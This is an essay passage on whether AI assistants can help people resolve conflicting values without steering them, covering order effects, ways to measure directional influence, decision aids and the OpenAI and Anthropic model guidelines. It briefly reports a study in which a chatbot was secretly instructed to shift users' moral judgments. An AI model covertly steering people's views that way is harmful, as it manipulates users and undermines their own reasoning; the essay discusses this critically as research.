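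The question then is which paths are acceptable. If a path is acceptable only when nobody else influenced it, hardly any conversation qualifies. If the person only has to hear true and relevant things, even the chatbot that Teng and colleagues told to secretly shift people's moral ratings could qualify. It could try to shift them just by choosing which considerations to raise. To rule that chatbot out, the standard has to cover what the helper is trying to do and whether it hides this, as well as whether what it says is accurate. By that standard, the chatbot's influence would be wrong even if it led someone to a judgment they could have reached alone and were glad to hold.

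## What neutral help would require

A helper that secretly pushes people towards one conclusion is not neutral. It is harder to say how a helper with no such aim should behave, since it still has to choose what to raise first. Neutral help could mean several things.

| Standard | What the helper must do | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No influence | Leave the person where they would have ended up alone | The person may stay misinformed |
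| No favoured direction | Cause no average shift towards any conclusion | Each person's answer may depend heavily on the order |
| Same result in any order | Lead the person to one endpoint, whichever question comes first | That endpoint may be the helper's favourite |
| Equal treatment of repairs | Give every way out of the conflict the same space and care | The helper decides what counts as one way out |
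| User control of order | Let the person choose what to discuss next | The person may never get past their first thought |
| Disclosure | Explain how it chose its questions and what it may favour | The influence may be just as strong |

### Why some influence is unavoidable

The best-known argument that nobody can avoid influencing choices comes from *Nudge* (2008), by the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. They imagine the head of a school catering service who discovers that the position of each dish affects how many children take it. She could arrange the food to improve the children's health, to raise profits or at random. She could also try to be neutral by getting the children to pick what they would have chosen on their own, but if their choices depend on the arrangement, there is nothing they would choose independently of it.

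The person with the job offer may be in the same position. If their answer depends on which subject comes first, then without help their decision would have depended on what they happened to think of first. Even a question with no slant can have an effect, because just asking people to reflect on their values can change the priorities they report, as Rahman and colleagues note.

Having no influence would often be a bad aim anyway. Someone who didn't know that the new job involved constant travel would want a helper to tell them, even if it changed their decision.

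Thaler and Sunstein conclude that planners should steer people towards what makes them better off, as judged by the people themselves. The economist Robert Sugden has long objected that people often have no context-free preferences for a planner to consult. His objection is especially strong when the person would be content with either outcome, because the helper then can't use that person's judgment to decide which way to steer.

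*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) makes a similar argument about AI systems. Bias can enter through the training data, the algorithms and users' interactions with a system, and people disagree about what neutrality is. But the paper quotes the philosopher Joseph Raz's remark that neutrality "can be a matter of degree" and proposes eight techniques for approximating it. Some apply to a single answer, some to a whole system and some to all the AI models in use.

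Raz's point is a good reply to the cafeteria argument. That argument shows that every arrangement has some effect, but not that all arrangements have equal effects. The head of catering can put the fruit next to the cake or hide it in the kitchen. Likewise, an assistant can mention the partner in its first reply or leave the partner out.

Intentions matter too. The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch argued in 2010 that when someone deliberately shapes another person's choice by means other than rational persuasion, the choice partly reflects the influencer's tactics rather than the chooser's own evaluation. An accidental influence of the same size doesn't give anyone else control over the choice.

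### Measuring the order gap and the directional effect

If neutrality is a matter of degree, it helps to measure it. Suppose researchers want to know how an assistant affects people's views on the doctrine of double effect. They randomly assign people to one of two orders of the trolley cases, with or without the assistant. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares who endorse the doctrine without help in each order, and q₁ and q₂ the shares who endorse it with help. Then

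order gap with help = |q₁ − q₂|

directional effect = (q₁ + q₂)/2 − (p₁ + p₂)/2.

The figures below for people without help come from the 2012 study of philosophers. The effect it found on the doctrine did not replicate, so the figures are only an illustration. Both assistants are invented.

| | Switch first | Push first | Order gap | Average | Directional effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 62% | 46% | 16 points | 54% | |
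| Assistant A | 70% | 70% | 0 | 70% | +16 points |
| Assistant B | 74% | 34% | 40 points | 54% | 0 |

A company that tested only for order gaps would approve assistant A, which removes the path dependence but raises support for the doctrine in both orders. An assistant that talked everyone into the doctrine would also have an order gap of zero, so removing path dependence can itself be a way of steering people. A company that tested only for average shifts would approve assistant B, whose average shift is zero only because it raises support by 12 points in one order and lowers it by 12 in the other.

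Weighting the two orders equally is also a choice. If three quarters of people would ordinarily see Switch first, the unhelped average is 58% and assistant B's is 64%, so the same assistant has a directional effect of +6 points.

An assistant could do well on both measures and still change many minds. If 62% of people endorse the doctrine with or without help, the assistant may have talked 38% of the group out of it and another 38% into it. Then 76% of the group would have reached a different conclusion than they would have alone. Researchers can't count these people directly, because nobody can have the same conversation for the first time both with and without help.

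A directional effect also doesn't always mean that an assistant has argued for something. Assistant A might ask people which of their judgments they are surest of, and help them keep it. If 70% are surest of judgments that support the doctrine, 70% will endorse it in either order. An assistant that just praised the doctrine could produce the same figures. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to record beforehand how sure people were of each judgment, then check whether those who changed their views gave up the judgments they were least sure of.

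Small experiments are unlikely to settle the matter. With 100 people in each of the four groups, and percentages similar to those in the unhelped groups, the margin of error on the difference between the helped and unhelped order gaps is about 19 points, which is larger than the original gap. Reducing the margin to five points would take roughly 1,500 people per group.

### Giving every repair the same treatment

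A helper could avoid favouring a conclusion by showing the person every way to resolve the conflict. In the trolley example, it could describe all three repairs at the same length and with the same care.

A neutral helper would first have to decide how to count the ways of resolving an inconsistency. Someone can deny that Switch and Push are alike because pushing uses the man as a means, because it violates his rights, or because it introduces a new threat instead of redirecting an existing one. If the helper lists these reasons separately, three of its five options keep both original verdicts, compared with one of three if it groups them. Craig Fox and colleagues have found that people tend to spread their choices over whatever categories they see, which is called partition dependence. The longer list may therefore lead more people to keep both verdicts.

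Equal treatment is also the wrong response to a factual mistake. If the person thinks the new job is an hour away by train when it is four hours away, the helper should correct them rather than give commuting the same space as the other options.

Even seeing the options together can change how people judge them. In 1996, Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay for a used music dictionary. Those who saw only a dictionary with 10,000 entries and a perfect cover offered $24 on average, while those who saw only one with 20,000 entries and a torn cover offered $20. People who saw both offered $19 for the smaller one and $27 for the larger. The number of entries meant little until they had something to compare it with. Seeing the repairs together may help people notice what they would give up with each, but it also leads them to give more weight to differences that are easy to compare,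 such as salary.

The number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable. Someone with five conflicts, each with three possible repairs, has 243 combinations to consider. If the conflicts are related, settling them one at a time can make the result depend on their order again. A helper who shows only a few combinations has to choose which ones to show.

### Letting the person choose the order

*Reflective Agency* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes five principles for AI journaling tools and similar systems. One is that the user, not the software, should start the reflection. The paper cites a study in which people found unprompted AI suggestions intrusive while journaling, and another in which suggestions after the fact preserved people's sense of authorship better than suggestions in real time.

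A sense of authorship doesn't show that someone has avoided path dependence, though. A person may choose to begin with the promotion because they spoke to their new boss that morning. If the assistant follows their lead, that conversation may determine what they conclude.

The assistant also has to decide what to ask next. *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* (Lang, 2025) discusses proposals for a "Socratic AI" that would question people without promoting any values. Lang doubts that such a system could be completely open about values, because something would have to determine which questions and objections it raised. User control therefore removes only part of the assistant's influence. User control works better if the person chooses where to begin and the assistant makes sure the other main considerations come up before the person decides.

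### What survey researchers, doctors and counsellors have tried

Researchers who ask people to value unfamiliar things, such as a cleaner river, have faced this problem too. In 1993, Robin Gregory, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic advised them to work as architects, who help people build a defensible value, rather than as archaeologists, who uncover an existing one. In 1999, John Payne, James Bettman and David Schkade developed the idea into a "building code" for preferences.

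If there is no finished preference to uncover, people can judge an interview by how it was conducted, but not by whether it found the right preference. Payne and colleagues wanted interviewers to guard against common faults, such as framing the problem too narrowly, overlooking important objectives or options, and avoiding trade-offs. Interviewers should also check whether an answer holds up when the question changes. For the person with the job offer, that would mean asking whether they had considered working remotely, what they would give up for the higher salary, and whether they would give the same answer if they thought about their partner first.

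This standard permits many different endpoints. It can reveal that a decision rests on a narrow view of the problem, but it gives no basis for choosing between two decisions that both meet it.

Doctors use decision aids, such as leaflets and websites, to help patients choose between treatments. Under the international standards for these aids, developers should present the good and bad features of each option in equal detail and order them in a balanced way. Many aids also include values clarification exercises, in which patients might rate how much each possible outcome matters to them. Holly Witteman and colleagues reviewed trials of these exercises in 2021 and found that they reduced the share of patients whose choices conflicted with their stated values by about four percentage points. This benefit is modest, and the measure doesn't show whether the exercise influenced the stated values,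 so an exercise that pushed a patient's values and choice in the same direction would look like a success.

The order of information can matter even in a carefully designed decision aid. In a trial that Peter Ubel and colleagues reported in 2010, 663 women at high risk of breast cancer read about tamoxifen, a drug that can help prevent it. Those who read about the risks first thought more favourably of the drug than those who read about the benefits first. The difference disappeared among women who were also told about other health risks they faced. This suggests that a helper can sometimes reduce the effect of order by supplying missing context. But the added context may itself favour one conclusion, so anyone using this method should also check whether it shifts people's views in one direction.

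Counsellors have tried hardest to avoid giving direction. Carl Rogers, who developed non-directive therapy in the 1940s, wanted therapists to reflect clients' feelings back to them without advice or judgment. In 1966, Charles Truax analysed recordings from one of Rogers's own cases. He found that Rogers responded with more warmth and empathy to some kinds of statement than to others, and that several of the favoured kinds became more frequent as therapy went on. One case can't establish that Rogers's responses caused the change, but it shows that a committed non-directive therapist responded selectively.

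Genetic counsellors have a similar ideal, since they often help people with decisions such as whether to have a child. Their profession explicitly required them not to direct people, yet Susan Michie and colleagues studied 131 consultations in 1997 and counted an average of nearly six statements of advice in each. An instruction to be neutral is therefore weak evidence of neutrality, both in humans and in the thinking partners that Rahman and colleagues tested.

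### Changing the order and starting again

Ohio has long rotated the order of candidates' names between precincts. Joanne Miller and Jon Krosnick used this to study Ohio's 1992 elections and found that candidates gained about 2.5 percentage points on average from being listed first. Rotation gives each candidate a similar share of that advantage, though it doesn't stop voters from favouring the first name.

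If an assistant randomly chose which consideration to raise first, no conclusion would benefit systematically, and no company could pick the order that suited it. But each person's conclusion would still depend on the order they happened to get. Thaler and Sunstein make this point about school cafeterias, where arranging the food at random would leave children at some schools with worse diets than children at others. Randomization evens out the effects of order across many people, which is enough for an election, where votes are added together, but not for one person deciding whether to move.

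Someone who wants to know whether the order affected their own answer has to go through the questions again in a different order. Reversing the order is a better check than choosing one at random. In List's model, the person always gives up whichever of the three trolley judgments comes last. If they reverse the order, that judgment comes first, so they keep it and give up a different one. A random order would end with the same judgment a third of the time and miss the effect. The original and reversed orders together show only two of the three possible outcomes. To find the third, the person would need an order that ends with the judgment that was in the middle.

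Real people remember their first conversation, which makes the second less independent. In 2008, Edward Vul and Harold Pashler measured how much this matters for factual estimates. They asked people to guess figures, such as the share of the world's airports that are in the United States, and later to guess again. Averaging a person's two guesses helped about a tenth as much as getting another person's opinion when the second guess came immediately, and about a third as much when it came three weeks later. Values may have no correct figure for an average to approach, but the result suggests that a second conversation tells people more if they wait before having it.

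A person could also give their original judgments to a second assistant that has not seen the first conversation. This makes the second set of questions more independent, though two assistants from the same company may share a bias, and the person will still remember the first conversation. If the two conversations lead to different conclusions, the helper should say so. The conclusions can't be averaged when the choice is whether to accept a job.

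Waiting may help even without a second conversation. The shift in priorities that Rahman and colleagues found had mostly gone by the next dilemma, so someone who slept on their decision might make it with their usual priorities. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested ways to slow people down, including making them wait for an AI's recommendation or decide for themselves before seeing it. These methods reduced people's reliance on wrong advice more than explanations of the advice did, but people liked them less. The participants were choosing ingredients for meals, a task in which the researchers could define a wrong answer. A company whose users can easily switch to a quicker assistant has little incentive to make them wait.

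### Keeping a record and leaving a conflict open

A person can only undo a revision if they know what they thought before, which is another reason to keep a record of their original judgments. The record should use the person's own words, because people can accept a false one. In 2012, Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg had 160 people rate moral statements on a form that then secretly reversed the meaning of some of them. When the researchers asked them to explain their answers, 69% accepted at least one reversed statement as their own view, and many argued for it.

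Even with an accurate record, an adviser must decide how much authority to give it. Lang calls this the Anchoring Problem. The adviser can follow whatever the person values now, or hold them to the values they started with. Suppose someone who has resolved to give up meat is staying with a generous host who serves it. An adviser that follows their present wishes may mistake a moment of weakness for a change of values, while one that keeps to the record may make the opposite mistake. Lang suggests that the adviser point out the discrepancy and work through it with the person. This is better than deciding for them, but the adviser still chooses which discrepancies to point out.

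Keeping every choice reversible can also make people less satisfied. In 2002, Daniel Gilbert and Jane Ebert let photography students keep one of two prints they had made. Students who could still swap their print later liked it less than students whose choice was final. This is a reason to treat a decision as final once it is made, but the person can still reconsider the values behind it. For example, someone can take a job and still reconsider how much their career should matter to them.

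For the same reason, a helper doesn't always need to remove the conflict. Like Sartre's student, the person can decide which commitment comes first this time. Any influence from the order of the conversation then affects one decision instead of many. Kim and colleagues similarly recommend that software leave room for several interpretations of an experience instead of fixing its meaning early.

Leaving the conflict open is not neutral when there is a deadline. If the person never answers the offer, they keep their current job and stay with their partner. A helper who says "there's no need to decide yet" should mention when the offer expires.

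### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how it wants its models to behave. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI organized the current version, dated 29 October 2026, around five values, including human agency. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage that is directly relevant to people with conflicting values. In it, OpenAI warns that a model which "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency. The model should consider how users might respond to new information or more time to think, and may help them reflect, but it should not treat a prediction of what they might decide "as a decision the user has already made".

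This requirement rules out an assistant that fixes inconsistencies in users' values without telling them. It gives less guidance when a user's eventual decision depends on the order of the conversation, because the assistant then has no single decision to predict.

日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026) reports an OpenAI example of a small conflict of this kind. A user who previously asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse now asks it to order a chocolate lava cake. OpenAI considers it a violation either to go straight ahead with the order or to refuse flatly. The model should ask whether the user intends an exception this time or would like to wait a little before deciding. That leaves the decision with the user, but the recommended question doesn't mention that they could also resolve the conflict by withdrawing their earlier request.

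Other rules in the new version would also help. Models should distinguish what users have said from what the model has inferred, and briefly explain important trade-offs when users are likely to want to compare approaches. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), models should approach questions objectively by default. Users can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but a model should not adopt one because it thinks they want to hear it. Following this rule would make models less likely to build on whatever the user said first.

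OpenAI's reasons for these limits go beyond individual conversations. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that if OpenAI's models obeyed only the instructions the company thought good for society, it would end up "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". An earlier version of the spec, described in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, told models to avoid "steering users with an agenda". An assistant that follows this instruction can still steer users without having an agenda.

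Anthropic's equivalent document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), plays a central part in training its Claude models. One of its lead authors is Joe Carlsmith, the philosopher who doubts that people's values determine a single ideal way to reflect. The document says Claude should protect people's ability to reason for themselves and respect their right to reach their own conclusions. Claude should offer balanced perspectives where relevant and be wary of promoting its own views, partly because it talks with so many people that even a slight push could affect society. The document also treats influence that Claude would not be comfortable disclosing as a warning sign.

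That test would catch the chatbot with secret instructions in Teng and colleagues' experiment, but not an assistant that always happens to mention careers before relationships, because that assistant has no hidden aim to disclose. OpenAI's rules on objectivity and trade-offs and Anthropic's on balance and manipulation also cover what a model brings up and why, but not which of two relevant considerations it should raise first. Nor do they require it to check whether the user would have answered differently if it had started with the other.

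Models also don't always follow the rules. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six companies against written rules like these. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84% on Anthropic's constitution at the time, and GPT-4.1 averaged 79%, with lower scores on some important rules, including the one against political manipulation. Both models are now well out of date. But a test that scores each reply separately would miss an order gap in newer models too, because the order of the replies could affect which values people end up with even if every reply is balanced.

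### Openly partisan assistants

If no assistant can be perfectly neutral, one alternative is assistants that openly take sides. Some already exist, such as Father Justin, a chatbot that Lang describes as offering Catholic advice on faith. A user who knows an assistant's commitments can allow for them and consult another assistant with different ones.

Lang objects that people have little reason to choose such an adviser unless they already share some of its values. Someone torn between two sets of values makes much of the decision they wanted help with when they pick an adviser. Lang also expects an adviser with fixed commitments to respond to every doubt by defending them, which could discourage people from changing their minds.

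Knowing about a slant may not be enough to correct for it. In 2005, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had people estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers, some of whom earned more when the estimates were too high. When the advisers disclosed this, people discounted their advice, but not by enough. In 2015, Loewenstein and colleagues had people fill in a hypothetical directive for their end-of-life care, with one option already selected. Telling people about the preselected option and letting them change their answers did little to reduce its effect.

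The form of the disclosure may matter. In Gao and colleagues' writing experiment, people who saw a chart of the AI's supposed values put more of their own words into their essays. A more personal chart, which also compared those values with the writer's own, did not have this effect.

Disclosure is still useful even if it doesn't weaken the influence. It lets people refuse the help, look for another adviser or complain, and it makes a secret agenda harder to maintain.

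Two partisan assistants might work better than one. The person with the job offer could hear the best case for accepting from one and the best case for declining from the other. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* allows for something similar across all the AI models in use, since slanted models could balance one another. But the trolley example has three repairs, so two advocates would not be enough, and someone would have to decide which positions deserve an advocate.

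One of the advocates also has to speak first. In 1959, Norman Miller and Donald Campbell had people read the two sides of an injury lawsuit. When people read one side, waited a week, read the other and judged immediately, the second side had the advantage. When they read the sides back to back and judged a week later, the first side had the advantage. Even if two assistants are equally honest and skilful, the person's decision could therefore depend on which spoke first and how long the person waited.
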